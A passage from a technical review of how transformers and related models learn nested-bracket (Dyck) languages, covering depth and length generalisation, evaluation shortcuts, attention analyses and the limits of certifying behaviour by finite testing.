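A model generalised on Dyck-1 but none did on Dyck-(1,4), which is odd because theorists generally consider the capped language easier. The prediction task may explain the difference. For Dyck-1, the correct prediction depends only on whether the depth is zero. If the model averages opening brackets as +1 and closing brackets as −1, the average is zero exactly when the depth is zero, whatever the length. For Dyck-(1,4), the prediction also depends on whether the depth is 4, where no more brackets may open. The average at depth 4 shrinks as the string grows, so the model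 has to take the length into account.

Altabaa and colleagues found no positional encoding that worked on every task. Only models without positional encoding generalised on uncapped Dyck-1. Sine and cosine encodings worked for retrieving a symbol by its position, while encodings based on relative distance worked for finding what followed the last occurrence of a symbol. A model that has to do all three tasks therefore can't simply omit positional encoding.

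### Deeper nesting

In an older paper, *Pushdown Layers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested greater depth directly. They trained six-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of Dyck-(20,10), then gave them unfinished strings nested 15 to 50 levels deep and scored their choice of closing bracket. An ordinary transformer chose correctly 40.6% of the time. Guessing among the 20 types would give 5%, so the model had kept some information about the open brackets.

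Murty and colleagues compared this model with one that keeps a tape, a list of how many times each symbol has become part of a larger completed unit. After each new symbol, the second model predicts whether the symbol joins an earlier unit, then updates the tape.

If the model joins each closing bracket to its partner, the tape holds 0, 1, 1 after `( [ ]`, and the only 0 belongs to the bracket that is still open. The network converts each number into a learned vector and adds it to the vectors that attention compares, so attention can learn to skip brackets that have already closed.

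In the hard-attention construction of Yao and colleagues, the network works out which brackets have closed one level at a time, using one layer for each level. The tape makes this information available for all levels at once, as long as the earlier joins were correct. The scores are percentages of correct closing brackets:

| Test | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with a tape |
|---|---|---|
| Partner 50 symbols back | 90.0 | 96.5 |
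| Partner 100 symbols back | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| Partner 200 symbols back | 40.6 | 61.2 |
| Partner 300 symbols back | 14.1 | 42.9 |
| Nesting 15 to 50 levels deep | 40.6 | 68.3 |

The tape raised accuracy on deep nesting by 27.7 percentage points, but the model still got nearly a third of the brackets wrong. A single score for depths 15 to 50 also doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls with depth. A model could get the same score by doing well at 15 levels and very badly at 50, or by doing moderately well throughout.

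The training data included the correct structure of each string, so the model did not learn to use the tape from strings alone. To make the comparison fairer, Murty and colleagues also trained the ordinary transformer to predict which symbols to join. The extra training signal therefore doesn't explain the gap by itself, and letting the tape influence attention appears to matter.

The depth test doesn't fully separate depth from distance. In a string 50 levels deep, at least 98 symbols lie between the outermost bracket and its partner, and the table shows that accuracy also falls with distance. Some of the errors on deep strings may therefore be due to distance rather than depth.

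Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, trained models on Dyck-2 strings 32 symbols long with a depth of 4, then tested them on strings of the same length while raising the depth in steps to 12. In a second test, they kept the depth fixed and raised the length to 128. Their one-layer MapFormers remained nearly perfect in both tests. The comparison transformers needed two layers to do well even on strings like those in training, and they failed on longer or deeper ones.

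A MapFormer changes rotary encoding so that the angle depends on the symbols themselves. It learns how far each symbol should rotate the vectors and adds up the rotations from the start of the string. On Dyck-2, the trained model used opposite movements for the opening and closing brackets of each type and separate directions for the two types.

One can picture the running total as a point on a map. A `(` moves one step east and a `)` one step west, while a `[` moves one step north and a `]` one step south. Every completed pair brings the model back to where it was before the pair opened. For the prefix `( [ ( ) ]`, the points are:

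| Symbol | Steps east | Steps north | Latest opening bracket at this point | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 0 | first `(` | `)` |
| `[` | 1 | 1 | `[` | `]` |
| `(` | 2 | 1 | second `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 1 | 1 | `[` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | 0 | first `(` | `)` |

The point alone doesn't identify the stack, since `( [` and `[ (` lead to the same point. But the latest opening bracket at the current point is always the one that must close next, so attention can look it up, much as the second layer does in the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues. The running total does what the first layer does in that construction, which may be why one layer is enough.

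This also suggests why MapFormers can handle deeper strings. A completed pair brings the model back to the same point whether the pair opened at depth 4 or depth 12, so the comparison doesn't change with depth. There may still be a limit, because the movements are rotations and enough of them eventually lead back to an earlier angle. A test that stops at depth 12 doesn't show at what depth this would start to cause errors.

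Rambaud and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of predicted symbols that are legal with the share of legal symbols that the model predicts. High values are easy to reach on this task because three of the four brackets in Dyck-2 are legal whenever a bracket is open. A model that always predicts all four would have an F1 of about 0.86 by the usual formula, without tracking anything. The MapFormers' nearly perfect scores are well above that, but a score of 0.86 for another model would be very little evidence that it tracks nesting.

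### Why training misses solutions that exist

Explicit constructions show that a single transformer can handle capped languages at every length, so a lack of expressivity doesn't explain the failures on them. When Altabaa and colleagues trained a transformer directly on strings of 256 pairs, it learned both languages with a cap of 4. Models trained on shorter strings evidently learned rules that fit those strings but failed beyond those lengths.

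The Dyck-1 result distinguishes even more clearly between what a network can express and what training finds. All five models in the successful configuration had the same architecture and could therefore express the same functions, but only one learned a solution that worked at 256 pairs. The evidence is less clear for Dyck-2 without a cap, because the known two-layer solution needs the string's length as an input and precision that grows with length. Failures there may reflect both what the network can express and what training finds.

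Generalizing to deeper nesting is harder than generalizing to longer strings, because training strings with capped depth fit an unlimited stack and a stack with just enough slots equally well. If a model learns something closer to the unlimited stack, the architecture or training method must have favored that solution.

Ordinary transformers seem to have only a weak preference of this kind. In 2020, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang trained two-layer transformers on uncapped Dyck languages and found that the second layer often attended almost entirely to the bracket at the top of the stack, as in the two-layer construction. But the pattern became less regular as the nesting got deeper. Discussing this study, Yao and colleagues suggest that the network has trouble learning a representation of depth that extends to deeper nesting.

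The designs that do better let the network repeat the same operation at every depth. A 0 on the tape can mark an open bracket at level 5 or level 50. In a MapFormer, closing a pair always undoes the movement that opened it. The fast-slow model applies one block repeatedly, though its tests on very long bracket sequences test generalization to greater length, not greater depth.

Some indirect evidence suggests that reusing the same weights helps with deeper nesting. The fast-slow study tested models on mazes larger than those in training. Five passes through one block reached 61% accuracy, compared with 51% for one pass through five different blocks, which had about twice as many parameters. The study didn't report the same comparison for brackets.

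The tape needs training data with the structure marked, and it uses more memory during attention. The fast-slow model has to process symbols one after another, so it is slower than designs that process a whole training string in parallel. MapFormers avoid these problems on Dyck languages only because they can add up the rotations in any order. When the order of the movements matters, they also have to process them one at a time.

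Better handling of brackets doesn't always improve scores on grammar tests. Murty and colleagues trained 16-layer models on newspaper sentences and tested whether the models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Adding the tape raised accuracy from 70.1% to 75.6%. Rambaud and colleagues trained a 12-layer MapFormer on web text. It predicted words slightly better than a transformer with rotary encoding but showed no clear improvement on the same grammar test.

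## When does a high score not show that a model tracks nesting?

A high score shows that a model tracks nesting only if no simpler rule, called a shortcut, would do as well on the same test. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the number of bracket types and on how the tester samples strings, makes invalid ones and scores the model.

### Rules that work without a stack

Dyck-1 has only one bracket type, so a model can solve it by counting, and a perfect score does not show whether the model can remember the order of open brackets.

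In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020), Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang trained two-layer transformers on 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols for each language. A string counted as correct only if the model predicted the full set of legal next brackets at every position. On strings of 102 to 126 symbols, a model without a start-of-string symbol got 98.88% of the Dyck-1 strings right and practically none of the Dyck-2 strings. Adding the start symbol raised the scores to 100% on Dyck-1 and 58.82% on Dyck-2.

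With several bracket types, a model can still predict many closing brackets correctly by remembering only the last symbol. After an opening bracket it predicts the matching closing bracket, and after a closing bracket it guesses. If every correct string of n pairs is equally likely, then on average (n + 1)/(2n) of the closing brackets, just over half, come directly after their partners. With two types, guessing gets half of the others right, so the model scores about 75% on closing brackets without storing a stack. With 20 types it scores about 53%.

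The number of bracket types can also change which architecture looks better. On the longest Dyck-2 strings, the best LSTM of Ebrahimi and colleagues scored 73.20% and the best transformer 58.82%, but on Dyck-4 the transformer scored 72.38% and the LSTM 60.24%. They suggest that the transformer, unlike the LSTM, benefited from the strings with fewer bracket types in the Dyck-4 training data.

### Longer strings are usually deeper

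Altabaa and colleagues give the same probability to every correct string of n pairs that stays within the depth cap, if there is one. Without a cap, the depth behaves like a random walk of 2n steps that never goes below zero and ends at zero. For long strings, the expected maximum of this walk divided by √(2n) approaches √(π/2), so the expected maximum depth is about √(2n) × √(π/2) = √(πn). Subtracting 1.5 makes the estimate more accurate for strings of ordinary length.

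| Pairs n | √(πn) | Average maximum depth | Strings that stay within depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 76.5% |
| 32 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 0.6% |
| 256 | 28.4 | 26.9 | practically none |

A model with room for exactly four open brackets might handle strings of any length that stay within depth 4. But it could store every stack in three-quarters of the 8-pair strings and in fewer than one in a hundred of the 32-pair strings, so a graph of its score against length would make it look unable to handle long strings.

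Testers can avoid this confusion by raising the depth while keeping the length fixed, as Rambaud and colleagues did, but the deepest strings then have little room for variety. A string of 16 pairs that reaches depth 12 must nest 12 of them inside one another, which leaves only four to place elsewhere. At depth 16, the only possible arrangement is 16 opening brackets followed by 16 closing ones. A model could complete that string by reading the first half backwards, without having to skip over brackets that have already closed. A good depth test therefore also needs strings long enough for brackets to open and close at many levels.

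### Most partners are close together

In random strings of 256 pairs, half of the closing brackets come directly after their partners. About 24% have at least 10 symbols in between, and about 7% have 100 or more.

Suppose a model for two bracket types always gets a closing bracket's type right when fewer than 100 symbols separate it from its opening bracket, and guesses otherwise. It gets about 96% of closing brackets right. Hewitt and colleagues instead average accuracy over distances, which reveals the failure on distant brackets. Such strings have 256 possible distances, from 0 to 510 symbols in steps of two, and the model is reliable at only 50 of them, so its average is about 60%.

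This average needs a large test set, because some distances are rare. A gap of exactly 256 symbols, for example, occurs only about seven times in 100 strings. Reporting the accuracy and the number of examples at each distance is more informative.

### Invalid strings can give themselves away

Testing a recogniser also requires strings that are not in the language. Random strings are a poor choice because a model can reject most of them by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. These numbers differ in about 90% of random strings of 64 brackets.

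A harder test changes a correct string slightly. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) does this by swapping an opening bracket with its partner, swapping two other brackets, or changing the type of one bracket. The table applies such changes to `( [ ] { ( ) } )` and shows which of two simple checks would detect each one. The first check counts open brackets separately for each type. The second looks for a closing bracket directly after an opening bracket of a different type.

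| Change | Result | Separate counts notice | Neighbouring symbols give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap `[` with its partner | `( ] [ { ( ) } )` | yes | yes |
| Swap `]` with `{` | `( [ { ] ( ) } )` | no | yes |
| Change `}` to `]` | `( [ ] { ( ) ] )` | yes | no |
| Swap the last two brackets | `( [ ] { ( ) ) }` | no | no |

The two checks together catch the first three strings. Only the fourth requires the model to track which unclosed bracket opened most recently. The second and fourth strings both come from swapping two brackets, so a single method can produce both easy and hard cases.

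Arps and colleagues used pairs of this kind to compare an ordinary transformer with three models that build a tree for each string but are trained without annotated trees. Each model had to give the correct string a higher probability than its altered version. On new strings of up to 96 symbols, the maximum length in training, all the models scored close to 100%. Testing on strings of up to 192 symbols revealed differences between the models that the near-perfect scores on shorter strings had hidden. The distance between the altered brackets also affected scores on these longer strings.

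Altabaa and colleagues avoid invalid strings because they consider it difficult to design a set that rules out shortcuts. They score a model only on the legal next symbols in correct strings. This is enough in principle, because an incorrect string either contains a first error after a valid prefix or ends with brackets still open, and a model that always identifies the legal next symbols would detect both problems. In practice, a test covers only the prefixes that the sampler produces.

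### Different scores for the same answers

A model for Dyck-3 could store only the current depth and the last symbol. After an opening bracket, it would predict the matching closing bracket. After a closing bracket, if any brackets are still open, it would predict another closing bracket of the same type.

On `( [ ] { ( ) } )`, this model predicts which of seven symbols (six brackets and the end of the string) are legal at nine points, before the first symbol and after each of the eight. It makes three mistakes. It predicts `]` after `]`, where the only legal closing bracket is `)`; `)` after the inner `)`, where the only legal one is `}`; and `}` after `}`, where the only legal one is `)`.

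| Score | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | overlap between predicted and legal symbols | 33 of 36, or 92% |
| Per-token accuracy | each decision about whether a symbol is legal | 57 of 63, or 90% |
| Exact legal set | points where the whole set is right | 6 of 9, or 67% |
| Closing-bracket accuracy | closing brackets in the string that the model predicted | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Full-sequence accuracy | strings with every set right | 0 of 1, or 0% |

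The opening brackets, which are legal throughout, inflate the first two scores. Closing-bracket accuracy excludes them, but it also excludes the first mistake, because the string opens a new bracket at that point.

"Per-token accuracy" can also mean how often the model's most probable next symbol is the one that follows. This measure is hard to interpret because even a perfect model can't reliably predict which bracket the sampler will open next, so the best possible score is below 100% and depends on how the strings are sampled.

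Full-sequence accuracy is the strictest of these scores, but it can still be well above zero without any tracking of nesting. Altabaa and colleagues calculate that, for uncapped Dyck-1, a fixed list of answers that treats the depth as zero only at the two ends of the string gets (n + 1)/(2(2n − 1)) of all strings of n pairs right. That is 26% for 32 pairs and 25% for 256.

The same list scores far higher on exact legal sets. A random string of 256 pairs returns to depth zero about twice before it ends, so the list is wrong at only about two of 513 points and scores 99.6%, although it does not depend on the brackets in the string. A tester should therefore calculate a fixed answer's score before treating a result as partial success. With two bracket types, the fixed answer's full-sequence score is almost zero because the legal closing brackets vary from string to string.

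### Attention to the top of the stack

Since scores can mislead, one might look inside the network for a stack. After a closing bracket, a program using a stack would next consult the latest bracket still open. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked whether the second layer of their transformers attended to that bracket. They called a model compatible with a stack on a given string if, at every closing bracket that left others open, at least one of its four attention heads gave most weight to the latest bracket still open.

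The model with a start symbol was compatible on all Dyck-2 strings of lengths it had seen in training, and on most longer strings. Its accuracy and compatibility fell together as the strings got longer, with a correlation of about 0.9 or more. This is good evidence that the model worked partly by attending to the top of the stack.

The model without a start symbol had almost no compatibility on Dyck-2, even on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, where its accuracy was close to perfect. It failed on longer strings, but a later theoretical result shows that a model without the stack pattern need not have learned something fragile.

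### Why completed pairs must cancel out

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, analysed two-layer transformers on bounded-depth Dyck languages. They assumed that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. They then asked what the second layer must do to predict perfectly on strings of every length.

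A completed pair has no effect on which symbols may come next, so its two brackets should have no combined effect on the prediction. For a closing bracket q that looks back at an earlier pair, let s(o, q) and s(c, q) be the attention scores of the pair's opening and closing brackets. The balance condition is

s(o, q) − s(c, q) = a

where a may depend on the type and depth of the pair but must be the same for every q. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If v_o and v_c are the vectors that the two brackets contribute, the pair therefore adds an amount proportional to

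e^s(o, q) v_o + e^s(c, q) v_c

This is zero if v_c = −e^a v_o. Because a is the same for every q, one choice of v_o and v_c makes the pair cancel at every query position.

Nothing in the condition requires attention to single out the top of the stack. The scores can all be equal, in which case a is zero and each closing bracket simply contributes the opposite of its partner. Suppose each combination of type and depth has its own direction. After `( [ ] { ( )`, the contributions are:

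| Symbol | Contribution |
|---|---|
| `(` | + (parenthesis at depth 1) |
| `[` | + (square bracket at depth 2) |
| `]` | − (square bracket at depth 2) |
| `{` | + (brace at depth 2) |
| `(` | + (parenthesis at depth 3) |
| `)` | − (parenthesis at depth 3) |

Only the parenthesis at depth 1 and the brace at depth 2 remain. The feed-forward network can identify the deeper of the two and predict `}`. Uniform attention divides the bracket signals by the length of the prefix, but layer normalisation rescales the result, so the signals from open brackets don't shrink on long strings. This network predicts perfectly at every length even though its attention is completely uniform. The C-RASP programs for capped Dyck languages, which also use only uniform attention, support the same conclusion.

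Wen and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild further conditions, a network of this kind that predicts perfectly at every length must satisfy the balance condition. Adding `[ ]` pairs to the end of the prefixes `( [ ]` and `{ [ ]` doesn't change the correct closing bracket, which remains `)` for the first and `}` for the second. If each added pair left a remainder r, then β pairs would add βr, which would eventually become much larger than everything else in the sum. After rescaling, both prefixes would give nearly the same vector, pointing in the direction of r, and the network could no longer distinguish them.

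In a trained network, the effects of an opening bracket and its closing bracket never cancel exactly, so they also prove an approximate version. For near-perfect prediction on strings of length N, the remainder from one pair, as a fraction of the total signal in a short reference prefix, must be at most a constant divided by N. This is because a string can contain almost N/2 completed pairs, and their remainders can add up.

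The proof that balance is sufficient uses a feed-forward network with six layers, whereas a standard transformer's has two. The network's width grows with the number of bracket types and the depth cap. The proof shows that solutions without a stack pattern exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

### What training produced

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with a single attention head on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on new strings of the same kind, but most had no stack-like attention pattern. Models that differed only in their random starting weights often learned very different patterns. On one test prefix, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Models whose attention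 was fixed to be uniform scored above 99%.

These results don't contradict the stack pattern that Ebrahimi and colleagues saw. Their networks had four heads and learned from strings with no depth cap, whereas Dyck-(2,4) caps depth at four and has only 31 possible stacks. With two bracket types at each depth, a balanced network needs eight directions to represent the open brackets. Training on deeper strings may favour attention to the top of the stack more strongly, but neither experiment tested this.

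A model may track nesting without showing a stack-like attention pattern, and a model that shows one may still fail at some depths. The stack-like transformer of Ebrahimi and colleagues got only 58.82% of the longest Dyck-2 strings right, and its accuracy fell from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20. An attention map shows what a network does only on the strings inspected. At greater depths, the first layer may not represent depth well enough for the second layer to find the right bracket.

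A network might not use an attention pattern that looks meaningful. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy Dyck strings, which requires no information about nesting. Some of these models had heads that attended mainly to closing brackets. This doesn't help with copying, and the models could copy each symbol through the connections that bypass attention.

Looking at a single weight matrix is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues prove that setting some of the weights in a large random transformer to zero can make it approximate either of two quite different networks, with any one chosen matrix the same in both. Their result does not rule out analysing all the weights together, which might even support a proof of correct behaviour.

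Balance is a more useful check than the shape of an attention map because it concerns the effect on the prediction. On strings of 400 to 500 symbols, models that violated the balance condition more did worse. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for predictions that changed when a completed block such as `( [ ] )` came before the string. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on the long strings.

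One can run the same comparison on a trained model without looking inside it, by inserting a completed block and checking that the predictions stay the same. This directly tests for one kind of error, but a model that ignored its input would also pass, so a test of accuracy is needed as well. These experiments kept the depth cap at 4. The balance theorem also covers only depths up to the cap, and the network in its proof has no direction for a fifth open bracket.

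## Can a finite set of tests certify behaviour at untested depths?

Test results alone cannot certify how a model behaves at untested depths. Any finite set of test strings has a maximum depth, m. Up to that depth, Dyck-k and Dyck-(k,m) contain the same strings, so every test has the same correct answer in both languages. A machine with m stack slots therefore gets the same perfect score as one with an unlimited stack, but fails at depth m + 1.

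Deeper tests raise m, but the same argument then applies to the new m. Many machines other than the one with m slots would also pass. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a machine can follow its specification for N inputs and do anything afterwards.

For a model that predicts the next symbol, a test that scores the full set of legal symbols can detect whether the model applies the depth limit m, because only Dyck-k, which has no limit, allows another opening bracket at depth m. The test can't detect whether the model would store the extra bracket, because a model could allow opening brackets at every depth and still have only m slots to store them.

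A model trained on capped data may be right to reject deeper strings, because the cap is part of the language it was shown. The data can be strong evidence for the cap. Suppose a sampler is equally likely to open or close a bracket, and the training strings reach depth 10 a hundred times without ever going deeper. Without a cap, the chance of this would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, so it is reasonable to infer that the language stops at depth 10. Rejecting strings of depth 11 is an error only if the tester intended the model to learn Dyck-k, and the training strings give no sign of that.

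### Assuming a limit on the number of states

A finite set of tests can certify a machine's behaviour at untested depths if the tester knows in advance how many states the machine can have. This idea goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 work on experiments with machines whose inner workings the experimenter can't see. Vasilevskii and Chow later independently developed the W-method, a procedure for constructing the tests from a specification. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the method's guarantee that a machine gives the correct output on every input if it passes all the tests and has no more states than the specification.

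Each test consists of three pieces joined together, as *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) explains. For Dyck-(1,2), whose automaton has four states (depths 0, 1 and 2, and failure), the pieces are:

| Piece | Choices | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing, `(`, `((` or `)` | reach each of the four states |
| Middle | nothing, `(` or `)` | follow each possible transition |
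| Ending | nothing, `)` or `))` | identify the state reached |

Removing duplicates leaves 19 strings, none longer than five symbols. Any machine with at most four states that classifies these strings correctly also classifies strings of any length correctly. The endings distinguish the states reached by the four starts, and since the machine has at most four states, it has no others. The middle symbols then determine where each transition goes, and therefore the whole machine.

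The guarantee fails if the machine has even one more state than the tester allowed for. The automaton for Dyck-(1,3) has five states and gives the same answers as the one for Dyck-(1,2) on all 19 strings. The shortest string on which the two languages differ, `((()))`, isn't in the set. To allow for a fifth state, the tester must use up to two middle symbols, which adds `((()))` to the set.

Each extra state allowed multiplies the number of tests by the number of input symbols. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the W-method produces on the order of n² × s^(e+1) tests, where n is the number of states in the specification, s the number of input symbols and e the number of extra states. For Dyck-(2,2), with eight states and four symbols, this is about 256 tests with no extra states and about 270 million with ten.

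Moore's example of a combination lock shows where the exponential growth comes from. The lock is a machine that behaves normally until it receives one particular sequence of inputs. Each symbol added to the code requires only one more state, but it multiplies the number of codes the tester has to try by s, the number of possible input symbols.

A neural network has far too many possible states for this method. The smallest LSTMs that Hewitt and colleagues trained had six hidden units. At 16 bits each, six units can take 2⁹⁶ states, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Allowing for all of them would require a number of tests with more than 10²⁸ digits. The trained network may use only a tiny fraction of these states, but a tester who sees only its answers can't tell. Vaandrager and Melse make the same objection to testing ordinary software. They write that there is usually no sensible way to bound the number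 of states from outside, since each additional true-or-false variable can double it. The bound 2^(dp) doesn't apply to a transformer, which stores more vectors as the string gets longer.

Another approach is to test every possible stack. With two bracket types, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 stacks of depth 20, few enough for a computer to test. A single string of about 4.2 million symbols could visit them all by closing and reopening brackets in a systematic order. But with two types the number of stacks doubles with each level, and with eight types there are about 10¹⁸ stacks at depth 20.

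Testing each stack once also doesn't cover every way of reaching it. The prefixes `( [` and `( ( ) [` leave the same stack, but a trained network may be in a slightly different state after each. An LSTM whose counter drifts a little with every completed pair could pass on the short prefix and fail on one with a thousand more completed pairs.

Vaandrager and Melse propose a weaker assumption than a limit on the number of states. They assume that the tester has a set of starting sequences and that every state of the machine can be reached by one of them followed by at most a few more inputs. The number of states this allows grows exponentially with the number of extra inputs, and they prove that the W-method's tests are complete for this larger class of machines too.

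This assumption suits faults close to normal behaviour, such as a wrong response to an unusual pair of commands, but is harder to justify for nesting. If the starting sequences reach depth 20 and the allowance is three inputs, the assumption rules out any state that first occurs at depth 24. A model that tracks deeper stacks must have such states, and a drifting counter may also enter new states only after long strings.

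### Assuming a limit on the complexity of the rule

Instead of counting states, a tester can assume that the model follows a fairly simple rule. Two different rules give different results on some string, so the tester wants to know how long the shortest such string can be.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines the length complexity of a class of rules as the smallest length n such that any two different rules in the class disagree on some string of at most n symbols. For automata with at most c states, it is no more than 2c − 2. Any two four-state automata that implement different rules therefore disagree on some string of at most six symbols. The automaton for Dyck-(8,10) has 1,227,133,514 states, including one for failure, so the bound is about 2.5 billion symbols.

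For richer classes, there may be no way to calculate a safe length. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same language. Given such a bound, the algorithm could compare the two descriptions on every string up to that length. No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars define the same language, so this class has no computable bound. A tester who knows only that a model follows some context-free grammar of limited size therefore can't work out in general when to stop testing.

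Yang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on length generalisation, prove that the same is true of C-RASP programs with only two layers of counting. Their proof uses equations whose variables must be whole numbers, such as x · y = z. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether a solution exists. For any equation, they construct a two-layer program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols form a solution.

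They then compare this program with one that rejects every string. The two programs differ only if the equation has a solution, and then only on strings long enough to encode one. If there were a computable bound on the length needed to tell them apart, one could decide whether any given equation has a solution by running the program on every string up to that bound. Since that is impossible, no such computable bound exists.

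There are only finitely many programs of any given size, so some finite test length is always enough to distinguish them, but no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for every size. The theorem also concerns the worst case, whereas the programs for Dyck-1 and Dyck-(1,4) disagree on a string of ten symbols. But even simple bracket programs can agree on all strings up to a great length. Raising the depth cap from 4 to 1,000,000 adds only 17 bits to the constant in the program, and the resulting language first differs from Dyck-1 on a string of 2,000,002 symbols.

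Some narrower classes do have computable bounds. The table shows whether each class can express the languages used in bracket tests. T is the largest constant in the program, and K is the number of first-layer heads.

| Class of rules | Sufficient string length | Bracket languages it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Automata with c states | 2c − 2 | any Dyck-(k,m), if c is large enough |
| A one-layer subset of C-RASP | order of T² | none |
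| A restricted two-layer subset of C-RASP | T to a power proportional to K | no bounded-depth language |
| Fixed-precision transformers without position codes | exponential in model size | not even Dyck-(1,2) |
| General two-layer C-RASP | no computable bound | Dyck-1 and every Dyck-(1,m) |
| Context-free grammars | no computable bound | Dyck-k and every Dyck-(k,m) |

The one-layer class uses only the total count of each symbol, so it can't distinguish `()` from `)(`. The restricted two-layer class can't compare a count with a constant, as in "at most 4 more opening than closing brackets", and Yang and colleagues prove that it therefore can't express any Dyck language of bounded depth. The exponential bound for fixed-precision transformers can't be improved in the worst case, but it covers models that round their numbers even inside attention, and these can't handle a depth cap of 2. So apart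 from automata, the classes with computable bounds are too weak to track nested brackets.

### Fewer, longer strings

The number of test strings matters as well as their length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) gives bounds that combine the two. For fixed-precision transformers without position codes, the theory gives no guarantee below a threshold length C, however many strings the training data contain. Just above the threshold, making the strings longer can help far more than adding strings.

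Their proof represents the difference between the correct rule and the learned one as an automaton. A random string is informative if it takes the automaton far enough to expose a disagreement, which may require C steps forward. With two symbols, each symbol moves the automaton forward with probability at least 1/2. If C is 10, a ten-symbol string is sure to take the automaton far enough only if every symbol moves it forward, which may happen in only one of every 1,024 strings. With 20 symbols, the probability of ten or more steps forward is at least about 59%. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 600.

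Experiments with ordinary gradient training followed the same pattern. In one task, a transformer had to detect when all 15 letters of an alphabet had occurred. Training on longer strings greatly reduced the number of training examples it needed to do well on strings five times as long.

The result doesn't carry over directly to brackets, because the automata in the proof track which letters have occurred and so never return to a state after leaving it. A machine that tracks brackets often has to return to earlier states. For example, it should be in the same state after `( )` as at the start. Longer strings also don't test greater depths if the sampler caps the depth.

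All these theorems assume ideal learners. Chen and colleagues analyse a learner that searches every possible rule for the simplest one that fits all the strings up to a given length. Henry and colleagues consider learners that choose among all the weight settings that fit the data, in one case at random. Gradient descent does neither, and in experiments on Dyck-1 by Altabaa and colleagues, it found a rule that works at greater lengths from one random starting point but missed it from four others.

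The definition of length complexity does not involve a learner, however, so part of the theory applies directly to testing. If the specification and the trained model both belong to a class with a known length complexity, and they agree on every string up to that length, then they agree on all strings. To use this result, a tester has to know how complex the model's rule can be, which is hard without looking inside the model.

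The tester would also have to try every string up to the required length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of strings grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier with access only to the model's answers must in the worst case check a number proportional to the total. With two bracket types, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ strings of 42 symbols, the shortest length that reaches depth 21.

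### What zero failures can show

Random testing offers a weaker guarantee but needs no assumption about how the model works. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of the strings in some distribution, and the tester draws N strings from it independently. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^N, which is below 5% whenever p is greater than about 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After N tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N, or 0.03% for 10,000 tests.

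The guarantee covers only the distribution that the test strings came from, and strings from that distribution may rarely be deep. Among random Dyck strings of 32 pairs with no cap on depth, only about 8.4 in a million reach depth 21 or more. A model that handled every string up to depth 20 and failed on every deeper one would have a 92% chance of passing 10,000 random tests. The conclusion that its overall failure rate is below 0.03% would be correct, even though it would fail on every string deeper than 20.

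The tester would need about 355,000 random strings to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. Sampling deep strings on purpose is much more efficient. If 300 strings of depth 21 produce no failures, the failure rate on strings sampled in that way is probably below 1%. But the tester then has to do the same for depth 22, and so on. No single distribution solves this, because for any distribution, strings beyond some depth make up less than one in a million of those sampled.

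The rule also assumes that the tester chose the model before drawing the test strings. Suppose a team trains 135 models, as Altabaa and colleagues did for each language, and keeps one that passes N tests. With so many models, a bad one is more likely to pass by luck. To keep the same confidence, the team must replace 3/N with about 7.9/N or test the chosen model again on new strings.

Training is a much larger selection of this kind, made from all possible settings of the weights. The sample sizes in Henry and colleagues' theorems include a term log(1/δ)/ε, where δ is the allowed chance of being wrong and ε is the failure rate. Setting δ to 0.05 gives the familiar 3/ε. The sample sizes also include a term that grows with the size of the networks, to account for the choice of weights. Testing a finished model on new strings does not require this second term.

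A program can pass every test and still make errors on other strings. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) searched for C-RASP programs that fitted about 800 labelled strings and tested them on about 200 more. For the language with one bracket type and a depth cap of 2, the program they found was correct on every test string but wrong on 0.25% of the training strings, or about two of them. By the 3/N rule, 200 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%, and an error rate of 0.25% is consistent with that.

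### Proof by induction

A proof by induction can cover infinitely many strings. For a stack, one would show that the memory is correct before the first symbol, and that if it is correct before any symbol, it is also correct after that symbol. Together, these two facts cover strings of every length and depth. The second is hard to prove for a trained network, whose state may take an enormous number of values.

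*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) solves this for arithmetic by limiting what the network sees at each step. The network, a small vision-language model (Qwen3.5-0.8B) with additional trained weights, keeps nothing from one step to the next. It reads three cells of a sheet, such as two digits and a carry, and gives the result for that column and the next operation. Ordinary code then writes the result on the sheet and moves to the next cells.

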